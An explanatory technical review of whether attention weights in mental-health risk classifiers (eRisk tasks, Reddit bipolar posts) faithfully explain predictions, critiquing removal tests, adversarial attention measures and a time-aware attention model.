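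Serrano and Smith first compared the effect of removing the sentence with the highest attention weight to that of removing a random sentence. In 8 to 12 percent of documents, removing the top sentence changed the prediction and removing the random one did not. The reverse happened in only 1 to 3 percent, so the weights did contain information about importance. But in 84 to 90 percent of documents, neither removal changed the prediction. Even when the top sentence's weight was 0.4 higher than the other's, the two removals often had nearly the same effect on the output. Serrano and Smith think that several sentences often carried the same evidence, though they were surprised to see this in such short documents.

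The researchers then removed items one at a time until the prediction changed, using four rankings: attention weight, random order, the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight, and the product of that weight and its gradient. Ranking by attention usually took fewer removals than random order, but often took more than ranking by gradient. In ten of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, the documents on which the gradient needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which attention did by at least 1.6 to 1.

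This makes sense because the gradient carries roughly the same information as a post score, which the attention weight leaves out.

The number of words that had to be removed to change the prediction also depended heavily on the encoder. Some of the models put attention directly on hundreds of words. When a recurrent encoder had processed the whole text first, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large share of the words. They had to remove far fewer when the encoder used only two neighbors on either side of each word, and fewer still when there was no encoder. In the models without encoders, attention ranked the words about as well as the gradient did, or better.

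These results are historical evidence about review classifiers, but the lesson about encoders agrees with what other researchers found when they changed the weights. The flip counts apply less well to risk models. Serrano and Smith left out documents whose prediction never changed, and they acknowledge that their measure counts only evidence for the predicted class. If a model predicted that a user was at risk, a high weight on a post about a helpful therapy session would count as a failure even if the post had a large effect on the score.

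### Removing the weight or the text

Serrano and Smith removed attention weights but left the text in place to test the attention layer separately from the encoder. If the encoder is contextual, the vectors of other posts still contain some information from the post whose weight was removed.

In the simplified LSTM described earlier, the five posts get a risk score of 0.68 with the same attention weights as before. Setting C's weight to zero lowers the score only to 0.65, because the encodings of D and E still contain some of C's content. Deleting C's text before the encoder runs lowers it to 0.51, even if the other posts' logits stay the same. A researcher who only set the weight to zero would conclude that C, the post on hopelessness, hardly mattered.

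Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, deleted words from the input itself, which is the right test for a clinician's question about what the user wrote. They averaged their results over five encoders and five datasets. With the additive form of attention that most risk models use, removing the word with the largest weight flipped 8.4 percent of predictions. Removing the word with the largest product of weight and gradient flipped 11.7 percent. Attention alone again did worse than a ranking that used more information, although neither method found a decisive word very often.

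### Histories unlike the training data

A shortened history may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the new score partly reflects how the model responds to unfamiliar input. This is probably less serious for posts than for words, because a history with one missing post still looks normal, while a sentence with a missing word looks odd. A model for early detection has to score incomplete histories anyway. But the training data may contain nothing like a history cut from 362 posts to three, or one that never mentions mood. This problem is more likely to affect sufficiency than comprehensiveness, because testing sufficiency usually requires removing far more posts.

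*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how little a model's behavior on full texts constrains its behavior on shortened ones. The experiment added a component that detects whether a text has been shortened, so that the system can respond differently when it has. On a task about clinical trial results, this raised the comprehensiveness score of attention from 0.13 to 0.61 and that of a random ranking from 0.05 to 0.65, while the F1 score on full texts stayed at 58.2. A developer would have to do this deliberately, but a high comprehensiveness score is weak evidence if the developer optimized the system for it.

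Shortened texts are unfamiliar to the original model, so one remedy is to train a new model on them. Madsen and colleagues masked the 10 percent of words with the highest importance in every text, retrained the model, and measured its performance. They then used the new model to recalculate the importance of the remaining words, masked the next 10 percent, and repeated the process until every word was masked. If the ranking is faithful, performance should fall faster than with random masking.

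They summarised each result as a percentage. A value of 0 means that the ranking did no better than random masking, and 100 means that performance dropped to its minimum as soon as masking began. For LSTM models with attention, some of the results were:

| Dataset | Attention | Best of three gradient-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (hospital discharge summaries) | 66.5 | 57.4 |
| SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 36.5 | 18.7 |
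| IMDB (movie reviews) | 29.8 | 32.5 |
| SST (sentences from movie reviews) | 15.7 | 37.8 |
| Anemia (hospital discharge summaries) | 7.6 | 4.9 |

Attention did much better here than in the flip experiments and was clearly behind only on SST. Of the two sets of hospital records, it did better on Diabetes than on Anemia, as it had in the earlier tests with changed weights. The agreement between two such different methods is fairly good evidence that the weights mean more in the Diabetes model.

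Retraining takes computing time and produces new models that differ from the one that produced the clinician's score. The test therefore measures how faithful attention tends to be for a type of model and a task, but it cannot show whether a particular user's highlighted post affected that user's score.

Removing posts can also leak the label. Suppose a researcher removes posts on hopelessness mainly from at-risk users, because those posts have high weights for these users. The few that remain belong mostly to low-risk users, so a retrained model can learn that a post on hopelessness indicates low risk. Madsen and colleagues argue that this can make a ranking look less faithful than it is, but not more faithful.

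**Training with gaps from the start.** A later paper with the same first author takes another route. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, set two conditions for a faithful attribution, meaning a set of scores that say how much each part of the input mattered:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict what happens when someone changes the input. If $\hat{\Delta}$ is the predicted change in the output and $\Delta$ the observed change, then $|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$ for a tolerance $\xi$ fixed in advance.
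- **Validity:** training prepared the model for the changed inputs.

Attention weights alone cannot meet the agreement condition for the five posts because they do not predict whether removing a post will raise or lower the total. Contributions predict the correct direction for all five, but not always the correct size. Post D has a contribution of −0.20 and a leave-one-out effect of −0.97, so contributions would meet the condition only if the tolerance were at least 0.77. The leave-one-out formula predicts the effect exactly in that design.

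To meet the validity condition, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on texts with masked words, so that a missing word is a normal input. A developer of a risk model could leave out random posts during training. This seems more useful to a clinician than retraining after removal, because the researcher can then test the same model that produces the scores. But random removal will rarely take out all of a user's posts about one symptom, so the developer should probably also train on histories with all of those posts removed. The developer has to do this before the model goes into use or in a further round of training, and Madsen, Ismail and colleagues expect a further round to give weaker guarantees.

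### Duplicate evidence

Even when every shortened history resembles the training data, removing one post at a time can miss repeated evidence, as in the earlier case of twenty similar posts on hopelessness. Suppose a user has written four such posts, each with an attention weight of 0.2 and a post score of +3. Six other posts share the remaining weight of 0.2 and have post scores of −1. The weighted total is 2.2, which gives a risk score of 0.90. Removing one of the four posts lowers the risk score to 0.88, so each has a comprehensiveness of only 0.02. Removing all four lowers it to 0.27, so their comprehensiveness as a group is 0.63.

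The remedy is to remove posts in groups, but there are too many possible groups to try them all. A user with 362 posts has 65,341 pairs of posts and far more groups of three or more. Grouping by symptom suits clinical use because a clinician is more likely to ask about hopelessness than about one particular post, but someone has to judge which posts express the symptom. Grouping by week or month would test a claim about a period of time.

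If a test removes a group of four posts, the baseline should remove random groups of four, preferably from the same period, because a larger gap in the history may change the score whatever the posts were about.

Recalculating the ranking after each removal also helps. In the retraining experiments, Madsen and colleagues could then find the second copy of a piece of evidence once the first was gone. On the Diabetes dataset, a gradient-based ranking looked faithful only when they recalculated it.

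### Why the measures disagree

Better experiments will not remove every disagreement, because the measures test different things. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this with a small example in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. A model has four input features and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing them one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Each of three explanations assigns importance values to the features and highlights its top two.

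Besides comprehensiveness and sufficiency, they calculate infidelity. They remove one feature at a time and average the squared difference between the change in the model's output predicted from the importance values and the actual change.

| Highlighted features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
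| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three measures ranks a different explanation first. The explanation that highlights features 1 and 2 perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but it comes last on the other two measures. Removing feature 3 or feature 4 alone changes the score little, but removing both lowers it by 19. This is because each can largely substitute for the other, like the repeated posts on hopelessness.

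Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation should describe the model's behavior accurately, but a list of highlighted posts could mean either that the score depends on those posts or that those posts are enough to produce it. Someone has to choose between these meanings before testing the explanation. They suggest basing the choice on what needs explaining, any disclosure rules, and the explanation's purpose.

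For a risk model, the clinical use narrows the choice considerably:

| How the clinician uses the display | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Takes a highlighted post as a reason why the score is high | Comprehensiveness, for the post and for its group |
| Reads only the highlighted posts to save time | Sufficiency |
| Relies on a number beside each post | Infidelity, or agreement within a stated tolerance |
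| Asks why the user was flagged at all | The smallest group of posts whose removal ends the flag |

Most clinicians would probably use a highlight in the first of these ways, so comprehensiveness seems the best default. The researcher should keep its sign rather than take the absolute value, because a post that lowers the score is not a reason for concern.

Some choices still remain, such as how to divide an effect that two factors produce together. Shanklin and colleagues discuss the notices in which American lenders must give their principal reasons for refusing credit. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the predicted risk by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. A method that splits the joint effect equally gives each of the first two factors 2, so a notice listing the top two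 reasons would omit both. Yet correcting either one would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting missed payments would.

In the earlier example of a non-linear final layer, removing the posts about either poor sleep or hopelessness lowers the risk score by their full joint effect. But if either symptom alone were enough to raise the score, removing only one symptom's posts would not change it. A careful test therefore removes each symptom's posts separately, then both together.

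### The same attention mechanism in two settings

A removal test that succeeds on one dataset may fail on another, even for the same model. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* examines a detector of fake speech, which includes both synthetic voices and recordings of a real voice played back to a microphone. The detector uses hand-designed acoustic measurements to direct its attention over 13 layers of a pretrained speech encoder. The test removed one layer at a time from the attention mechanism and compared the rise in the error rate with the attention the layer had received.

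This test supported the weights for replayed speech but not for synthetic speech. With only 13 layers and one trained model, the second result does not prove that the weights were unfaithful.

A simpler experiment suggests a reason for the difference. The detector also has a route from the speech encoder to its output that bypasses attention. Blocking the attention branch completely raised the error rate for replayed speech from 2.00 to 2.76 percent but lowered it for synthetic speech from 2.19 to 1.52 percent. The attention weights for synthetic speech therefore described a part of the model that made detection slightly worse.

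Before testing any ranking of posts, developers of risk models with more than one input could block all of a user's posts and check whether the score changes. Han and colleagues' model, for example, takes metaphors as well as tweets as input. If blocking the tweets barely changed the score, the weights on those tweets could not explain it.

The speech results are also averages over thousands of recordings, so even the favorable result does not show that the weights were right for any single recording. Similarly, a risk model's weights might pass the removal test on average for depression on Reddit but fail it for self-harm, for another platform, or for the user whose history a clinician is reading. The developer can run the test on that user's history and, next to each highlighted group of posts, show the clinician how much the score changes when that group is removed.

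## A faithfulness study on four eRisk tasks

Most tests of attention have used words in reviews or hospital records, but Amini and Kosseim (2025) tested attention over users' posts. They used trained adversaries and removal tests, and concluded that the weights in their model were highly faithful. The removal results support part of that conclusion, but the adversarial results probably don't, because a much simpler adversary would have done far better than the ones they trained.

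### The model and the data

The model has the simplest design of those discussed so far. It does not mix information between posts, and its final layer is linear, so each weight applies to one post's own text. Even a perfect faithfulness result for this model would not carry over to one with a contextual encoder, such as the model by Zhang and colleagues.

For each of four conditions, Amini and Kosseim trained the model on Reddit users from earlier eRisk editions and tested it on users from a later one:

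| Task | Training users (at risk / not) | Test users (at risk / not) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anorexia | 61 / 411 | 73 / 742 | 0.896 | 0.822 | 0.857 |
| Depression | 214 / 1,493 | 98 / 1,302 | 0.734 | 0.816 | 0.773 |
| Gambling | 245 / 4,182 | 103 / 2,071 | 0.971 | 0.981 | 0.976 |
| Self-harm | 145 / 618 | 152 / 1,296 | 0.860 | 0.684 | 0.762 |

Precision is the share of flagged users who carry the at-risk label, and recall is the share of at-risk users whom the model flags. Few of the test users are at risk, so a model that always predicted "no risk" would be correct for about 89 to 95 percent of them. The low recall for self-harm may be related to the length of the users' histories. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2021* (Parapar, Martín-Rodilla and colleagues, 2021) reports that at-risk users in the self-harm test data had written 336 posts and comments on average,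 compared with 128 in the training data.

Amini and Kosseim also compared the model with the systems entered in each contest, using latency-weighted F1, which multiplies F1 by a speed factor. The factor is 1 if the typical correct alert comes after a user's first post and falls to 0.5 if it comes after about 142 posts. The model ranked first of 55 for anorexia, second of 63 for depression, sixth of 50 for gambling and second of 56 for self-harm.

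These ranks overstate how well the model compares with the contestants' systems, because Amini and Kosseim used the test data to decide when to stop training, which version of the model to keep, and which threshold gave the best F1. The contestants had no such help. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2022* (Parapar, Martín-Rodilla and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure in which a server released the test users' writings one at a time and waited for a decision on every user before it sent more. For anorexia, the contestants also couldn't tune their systems for the latency-weighted measure, because, as Burdisso, Errecalde and Montes-y-Gómez (2019) note in *UNSL at eRisk 2019*, the organisers introduced it only after the task had ended.

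Amini and Kosseim acknowledge that a fair comparison needs unseen test data, and say they aimed to study the explanations rather than set a record. The model is accurate enough for that purpose. The tests of its explanations are separate, but the choice of threshold also affects one of them.

### Results of the two tests

For AtteFa, Amini and Kosseim trained each adversary twice, once from random parameters and once from a copy of the trained original. In 2022 they had found that an adversary learns to change its attention weights more easily than it learns to keep its predictions the same. They expected starting from a copy to help, because its predictions match the original's at first.

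The removal test started from each user's complete history and removed the posts with the largest attention weights one at a time. For users the model had flagged, it measured the percentage of posts that had to be removed before the prediction changed to "no risk".

| Task | AtteFa, random start | AtteFa, trained start | Posts removed before the flip, median | Posts removed before the flip, average |
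|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anorexia | 0.527 | 0.524 | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| Depression | 0.497 | 0.487 | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| Gambling | 0.512 | 0.731 | 11.3% | 16.0% |
| Self-harm | 0.538 | 0.539 | 1.6% | 4.6% |

The medians for depression and self-harm amount to very few posts. Depressed users in the test data wrote 361 posts and comments on average, according to Parapar and colleagues, so a median of 1.0 percent is about four of them. The averages are higher than the medians because some users stayed flagged much longer.

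The model never reclassified a "no risk" user as "at risk" during the removals. Once a flagged user's prediction changed to "no risk", it stayed that way, except for two users in the depression data. Their predictions returned to "at risk" after one more removal and then changed back to "no risk" for good.

### The case for high faithfulness

Amini and Kosseim's first argument is based on the adversaries. Their weights were very different from the original ones, at more than 0.9 of the maximum distance in all but one run, and their risk scores differed from the original scores by about 0.5 on average. Amini and Kosseim compare this with the behavior of a random predictor. They conclude that the model's predictions would get much worse if it attended to other posts, as one would expect if the original weights were faithful.

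They also relate the AtteFa values to their earlier experiments on made-up texts, where the value was about 0.5 when ten words in a text carried the sentiment. They infer that 10 percent or less of a typical user's posts are informative about the user's mental health. Other studies had found that signs of mental illness are sparse in social media posts, and the removal results seem consistent with this. On three of the four tasks, predictions flipped, on average, before 10 percent of the posts had been removed.

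This account is coherent because, if only a few posts carry the signal, faithful attention weights should concentrate on those posts, and the prediction should change sharply when those posts are removed.

On the made-up texts with a non-contextual encoder, AtteFa fell towards 0 as informative words became common. The gambling results do not fit this pattern well. Gambling required the most posts to be removed before the prediction flipped, which suggests that it has many informative posts and should have the lowest AtteFa. Instead it has the highest, 0.731, and an unremarkable 0.512 from the random start. Amini and Kosseim attribute the 0.731 to saving the adversary too rarely during training, and leave open why gambling needed more removals. On the other three tasks, AtteFa hardly varied, although the median number of removals differed by a factor of three.

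### What an adversary that ignores the posts would score

A calculation that does not appear in either of Amini and Kosseim's papers suggests a different explanation for the values near 0.5. It uses only the published figures and the assumption that the original model's risk scores are close to 1 for the users it flags and close to 0 for everyone else.

The number of users the model flagged can be calculated from its precision and recall. On the anorexia task, its recall was 0.822, so it found 60 of the 73 at-risk users. Its precision was 0.896, so it flagged 67 users to find those 60, or 8.2 percent of the 815 test users.

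Now suppose an adversary gives every user a risk score of 0 and puts its attention on different posts from the original. In the 2025 study, Amini and Kosseim calculate AtteFa for each user separately and then take the average. For the 748 users without a flag, the two models' risk scores are almost the same, so these users add nothing. For the 67 flagged users the scores differ by about 1, so each of them has the maximum value of 1. The result is

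$$\text{AtteFa} \approx \frac{748 \times 0 + 67 \times 1}{815} \approx 0.08$$

Such an adversary is easy to build in this architecture. If the final layer's vector $v$ is zero and its constant $b$ is a large negative number, every risk score is close to 0 whatever the user wrote. The scoring layer can then put the weight on any posts without changing the risk score.

The same calculation for all four tasks gives:

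| Task | Test users | Users flagged | AtteFa if the adversary always answers "no risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anorexia | 815 | 67 | 0.08 |
| Depression | 1,400 | 109 | 0.08 |
| Gambling | 2,174 | 104 | 0.05 |
| Self-harm | 1,448 | 121 | 0.08 |

Training was supposed to produce an adversary with very different weights but very similar predictions. An adversary that had learned only that most users are not at risk would have scored below 0.1. Amini and Kosseim's adversaries scored at least six times as high as this on every task, so the most likely explanation for the 0.5 is that their training failed.

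The average differences in risk score support the same conclusion. For anorexia, the difference was 0.476 from the random start. An adversary that gave every user a score just below 0.5 would produce almost exactly this difference, since 0.5 is equally far from 0 and from 1. A network with random parameters often begins with outputs near 0.5, so this adversary may have learned to change its attention weights without learning to predict anything. The run that began from the trained original is harder to explain, because its predictions agreed with the original's at first but ended up about as far away, at 0.481. In the gambling run from the trained start, the average difference was 0.581, which is worse than giving every user a score of 0.5.

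Amini and Kosseim do not publish the distribution of the risk scores, so the assumption about it could be wrong, but a moderate error would not matter much. For example, if flagged users scored 0.9, the others scored 0.05, and the weights were as far apart as in the reported anorexia run, the adversary that always answers 0 would get 0.13 instead of 0.08.

An adversary could also choose a constant other than 0. For every constant answer to differ from the original scores by about 0.5 on average, half of all users would need scores near 0 and the other half near 1. That would be very strange in a model that flags 8 percent of users and gets 97.5 percent of them right.

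None of this shows that the weights are unfaithful. If training had found the constant adversary, AtteFa would have been 0.08, but that would have been no more informative, because the constant adversary gets this value however faithful the original weights are. With so few flagged users, AtteFa can't distinguish faithful weights from unfaithful ones unless someone also checks what the adversary has learned.

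The inference that at most 10 percent of posts are informative has a related problem. The benchmark of 0.5 came from adversaries that had apparently failed completely on balanced data. A 0.5 on the unbalanced eRisk data has some other cause, and neither value measures how many posts are informative.

### The sign in the printed loss

The loss is the quantity that training makes as small as possible. For the adversary, Amini and Kosseim print it in 2025 as

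$$d + \frac{\text{JSD}}{0.693}$$

Here $d$ is again the difference between the two models' risk scores. With a plus sign, training would reward the adversary for having the same weights as the original, which is the opposite of what the test requires. The 2022 paper has a minus sign in the same place.

The plus sign is probably a misprint. With a plus, an adversary that started as a copy of the original would have had both terms near 0 from the beginning, so training would barely have changed it. But the reported weights moved by 0.78 to 0.94 of the maximum distance from that start. Only the training code could confirm the misprint, and it would be worth checking because the adversaries behaved so oddly.

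With the minus sign, the anorexia adversary from the random start reached an average loss of 0.476 − 0.916, or −0.44. Keeping the same attention weights and answering "no risk" for everyone would have given a lower loss of about 0.08 − 0.92, or −0.84, so training failed by a wide margin.

### What the removals show

The removal test is better evidence because it uses the original model and needs no adversary. Its main gap is that Amini and Kosseim report no control in which they removed random posts.

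In this design, however, there is good reason to expect the control to favor the weights. Removing a post lowers the user's total only if the post's score is above that total. Most of a flagged user's posts are presumably about ordinary things and score below it, so removing a random post should usually raise the risk score slightly.

Suppose a user has written 361 posts. Four are about hopelessness, and each has an attention weight of 0.2 and a post score of +3. The other 357 share the remaining weight of 0.2 equally and each have a post score of −2. The weighted total is 2.0, which gives a risk score of 0.88. Removing the four posts on hopelessness one by one lowers the total to 1.75, 1.33, 0.50 and finally −2. With a risk-score cut-off of 0.5, the flag disappears once these four posts, 1.1 percent of the total number, are removed. Four posts picked at random would include none of these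 four 96 percent of the time, and removing them would then raise the weighted total by about 0.01.

Real users may be less clear-cut. If many of them scored just above the threshold, small changes of any kind could remove the flag. Amini and Kosseim chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on these same test users, but they do not report its value, how far above it the flagged users scored, or how much of the total attention weight the removed posts held. If four posts held 95 percent of that weight, removing them would leave the model almost nothing to base a positive prediction on, and the flip would be unsurprising.

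Removing the highest-weighted posts never pushed an unflagged user over the threshold. If this model often gave its largest weights to strong evidence against risk, like the therapy session in the five-post example, some of these users should have crossed it. This suggests that high weights in this model go mostly to posts that resemble those of at-risk users, though many scores could have risen without reaching the threshold.

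In the two exceptions in the depression data, a removal turned the prediction back to "at risk", so the removed post must have had a post score below the user's total at that point. It was holding the risk score down, even though its weight was high enough to put it near the top of the list. Amini and Kosseim put such cases at fewer than 1 percent. But their test detects such a post only if removing it moves the risk score across the threshold, so there may be many more.

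In an earlier experiment on anorexia, the same researchers gave a model only a user's highest-weighted posts and then added more. As they added posts, precision tended to rise and recall to fall, so the model flagged too many people when it had only the top few posts. If the 2025 model behaves similarly, a clinician who read only the highlighted posts would think the user was at higher risk than the model predicted from the whole history.

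It is therefore reasonable to think that the prediction for a flagged user depended on the top-weighted posts as a group. But the test does not show that any single highlighted post was a reason for the flag, because it removed posts cumulatively, and the first post removed may have contributed little or even lowered the predicted risk. Nor does it show which posts kept the scores of unflagged users low.

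### Experiments that would settle the rest

Most of the remaining questions have fairly cheap answers:

1. **Controls for the removals.** Repeat them with random posts, and with posts in order of contribution. Report the attention weight removed before each flip and the change in the risk score at every step. This needs no new training, because the weights and post scores of the existing model are enough to calculate every result.
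2. **A competent adversary.** Train it from several random starts, report its F1 along with AtteFa, and reject any adversary that does worse than a constant answer. Then calculate AtteFa on equal numbers of flagged and unflagged users. A constant answer would score about 0.5 on such a sample, so a much lower value would mean that the adversary really did reproduce the predictions with different weights.
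3. **Separate data for the choices.** Select the version of the model and the threshold on users who are not in the test data, then repeat both tests.
4. **Equal weights.** Compare the model with a version trained on even shares, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did for their classifiers.

The first experiment seems the most valuable because it would replace an argument about the expected effect of random removal with a measurement. The second matters mainly to anyone who wants to use AtteFa on other risk models.

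Amini and Kosseim presented the study in September 2025. No replication seems to have appeared since, and AtteFa seems to have been used only in their own papers.

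## From weighted posts to dated symptoms

Removing a post can show whether the post affected the score. To tell a clinician that irritability two weeks ago raised the score, a developer also needs evidence about the symptom and the date. Lee and colleagues designed an attention mechanism that they say determines "which symptoms are the most influential for predicting future suicidality over time", where suicidality covers suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts. They support this claim with examples and averages of the attention weights, not with experiments that change the posts or their dates.

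### Symptom labels and a one-month forecast

The data come from three Reddit forums about bipolar disorder, in which periods of depression alternate with abnormally high mood and energy (mania). Lee and colleagues kept 818 users who said a professional had diagnosed them, and their 7,592 posts from 2008 to 2021. Four trained annotators labeled each post's most prominent mood as depressed, manic, anxious, irritable, in remission or other. They added a second label if the post mentioned psychosis or a somatic complaint such as insomnia. They also rated each post's suicidality as "indicator" (risk signs at most), "ideation", "behavior" or "attempt".

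Two psychiatrists checked 212 of the posts. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.88 for suicidality, 0.76 for mood and 0.72 for somatic symptoms. This is a strength, since most datasets in the field don't label symptoms.

To make training examples, the researchers cut each user's history into overlapping six-month sequences. A sequence's label is the highest level of suicidality in the user's posts over the following month. The model therefore predicts what someone will write, which is only a proxy for what they will do. Of the 5,961 sequences, 5,056 are labeled with the lowest level, 591 with ideation, 215 with behavior and 99 with attempt. There are about seven sequences per user, so many posts appear in several of them.

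### How time enters the attention weights

An encoder turns each post into a vector $e_t$, and a BiLSTM turns these vectors into new ones, $h_t$, that also carry information from earlier and later posts. The attention layer then calculates

$$\delta_t = \sigma(\theta - \mu \Delta_t)\, h_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{\exp(\tanh(F(\delta_t)))}{\sum_j \exp(\tanh(F(\delta_j)))}, \qquad g = \sum_t a_t h_t$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the time between the post and the latest post in the sequence, $\theta$ and $\mu$ are learned, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ produces a gate between 0 and 1. The gate shrinks the post's vector before the layer $F$ reduces it to one number. If $\mu$ is positive, the vectors of older posts shrink more. A small non-linear network turns the average $g$ into a probability for each of the four levels.

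A separate classifier predicts each post's symptoms from $e_t$, the vector before the BiLSTM. Training improves both predictions together, so learning to recognise symptoms shapes the encoder they share. But the attention formula doesn't use the predicted symptoms. The attention is "symptom-aware" only because it works on vectors from that encoder.

Suppose a display shows "irritability, two weeks ago, weight 0.3". The word "irritability" comes from the symptom classifier or an annotator, the date from the post's timestamp, and the weight from the attention layer. The model does not calculate how much irritability itself changed the prediction.

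### How well the model predicts

Lee and colleagues report a weighted F1 of 82.30 (out of 100) for the four levels, compared with 78.44 for the best competing model. A weighted F1 averages the F1 of each level in proportion to its size, so the lowest level, which is the largest, dominates the score.

Based on the published class sizes, a model that always predicted the lowest level would have a weighted F1 of about 77.9 and a weighted recall of 84.8, a baseline the paper does not report. Lee and colleagues' model clearly learned something, but it beat this baseline by only about 4.4 points on F1 and 1.8 on recall, where it scored 86.58. Only one of the five competing models beat the baseline on F1. These averages also can't show how well Lee and colleagues' model recognised the 99 sequences that preceded a post about an attempt.

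The symptom task improved the forecast a little. A version trained only to predict suicidality had an F1 of 81.62. Adding just the mood labels gave 81.77, adding just the somatic labels gave 79.35, and adding both gave the full model's 82.30. It is hard to explain why somatic labels lowered the score alone but raised it when combined with mood labels, so some of these differences may be noise. The symptom classifier had a weighted F1 of 61.24, so a display using its output would often put the wrong symptom beside a post.

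### Two uses of the weights as explanations

Lee and colleagues first use the weights to compare two sequences of posts from one user. The model correctly forecast a higher level of suicidality after one sequence than after the other. In the higher-risk sequence, the first of four posts had a low weight and the other three had higher ones. The researchers conclude that the symptoms in those three posts, including irritability, depressed mood and psychosis, were crucial for the prediction.

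The lower-risk sequence contains the same four posts, but with different weights. These weights can change without any change in how the model treats a symptom, because any additional post takes some weight from the others. If the additional post is later, it also increases every $\Delta_t$ and changes the earlier posts' vectors through the backward half of the BiLSTM.

The second use of the weights is to average them over all posts with a given symptom, separately for each level of future suicidality. As the level rose, the average weight fell for anxiety and rose for depressed mood and irritability. An average over many sequences is better evidence than one user's history, but it has no date, so it can't show when a symptom mattered. It also depends on sequence length, because longer sequences have a smaller even share. Length can't explain why anxiety and depressed mood moved in opposite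 directions, but it could distort the size of either change. Dividing each weight by the even share would correct for length.

The averages also don't show whether a symptom raised or lowered the predicted risk. The paper's text says irritability was more common in sequences that preceded ideation, behavior or an attempt. But its table gives a t-statistic of −6.07, which means irritability was less common in those sequences, so either the text or the table must be wrong. If the table is right, the model may have learned to treat irritability as evidence of lower risk, and the rising weights would not mean that irritability raised the predicted risk.

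### The finding on mania

In the two-sequence example, the fourth post describes a manic mood, and the model gave it a high attention weight in both sequences. For the lower-risk sequence, Lee and colleagues connect this weight with the lower forecast and infer that the user's state had improved. For the higher-risk sequence, they present the attention to mania as a new observation that needs validation and that contrasts with earlier clinical work, which had found that manic episodes contribute less to suicidality.

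So a high weight on the same post is taken as a sign of lower risk in one case and higher risk in the other. Both readings could be correct, because the BiLSTM can give the post a different vector in each sequence. But the weights are not evidence for either reading.

The high weight could have more ordinary explanations. The manic post was apparently the latest in the higher-risk sequence, and the model tended to give recent posts more weight. Manic posts were also less common before months with higher suicidality (t = −3.88), so the model may have used mania as a sign of lower risk.

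Clinical research gives some reason to doubt that mania alone raises risk much. The review *Prevention of suicidal behavior with lithium treatment* reports that suicidal behavior is far more likely in bipolar depression than in mania, especially when the depression has mixed features (accompanying manic symptoms). *Latent Profile Analysis of Suicidal Ideation in Chinese Individuals with Bipolar Disorder* found that severe depression was the main predictor of suicidal ideation whether or not manic symptoms were present. The paper raises the possibility that manic impulsivity leads to attempts without affecting suicidal thoughts, but it did not measure attempts.

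This is harder to resolve because each post in Lee and colleagues' data has only one mood label, even if it expresses both high energy and despair. If annotators labeled some of these mixed posts "manic", the average weight for mania would combine two groups with very different suicide risks. In *Mixed states vs. pure mania in the french sample*, 19 percent of patients in a mixed episode had attempted suicide in the previous year, compared with 6 percent of those in pure mania.

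### What the formula allows

The attention equation as printed limits what the weights can express, though the code may differ. Lee and colleagues do not discuss these limits.

The function tanh keeps every post's logit between −1 and 1. No post can therefore get more than $e^{1}/e^{-1} = e^2$, or about 7.4, times the weight of another. In a sequence of $n$ posts, the largest possible weight is

$$a_{\max} = \frac{e^2}{e^2 + n - 1}$$

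| Posts in the sequence | Even share | Largest possible weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Even the weights in the five-post example would be impossible, because post D had eight times the weight of post B. Amini and Kosseim apply tanh one step earlier, so their model has no such limit.

The limit hardly matters for most of these users, who averaged about nine posts each. It would matter if a developer applied the formula to longer histories. With 100 posts, the top post can receive at most 7 percent of the weight, even if it is the only one relevant to the forecast.

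The time gate has a different effect. Suppose that $\theta$ is 2, $\mu$ is 0.05 per day, and $F$ has no constant term. Without the gate, $F$ would give +2 for a post about hopelessness and −2 for one about football. If both posts are equally old, their weights compare as follows:

| Age of both posts | Gate | Weight of the hopelessness post divided by that of the football post |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 0.88 | 6.6 |
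| 30 days | 0.62 | 5.4 |
| 90 days | 0.08 | 1.4 |
| 180 days | 0.001 | 1.0 |

After six months the two posts get the same weight, regardless of their content. Their logits are then close to 0, while a recent post's logit can be anywhere between −1 and 1. The posts with the largest and smallest weights will therefore usually both be recent. Lee and colleagues observe that their model tends to focus on recent posts, but this may be an effect of the formula rather than a fact about bipolar disorder.

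This depends on the learned values, which the paper doesn't report. If $\mu$ were negative, the differences between recent posts would fade instead, and a constant term in $F$ could favor old posts as a group. By contrast, *Time-Aware Attention for Enhanced Electronic Health Records Modeling* (2025) plots the time weights that a model of patient records learned for each disease, which fell quickly for acute illnesses and gradually for chronic ones. With a similar plot, a clinician could see whether a risk model still distinguished between posts after three months.

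Old posts can affect the forecast even when their weights are low, because the gate changes only the weights and the average $g$ still uses the full vectors $h_t$. Twenty old posts with nearly equal weights could together determine the forecast, although none would stand out on a display. *MATA-Former & SIICU* (2026), which models intensive-care records, instead subtracts a time penalty from the logit itself, so a penalty of 5 leaves an event with less than 1 percent of the peak weight. The paper uses this to calculate the model's effective time horizon. Lee and colleagues' formula has no such horizon, because every post keeps at least 1/7.4 of the top post's weight.

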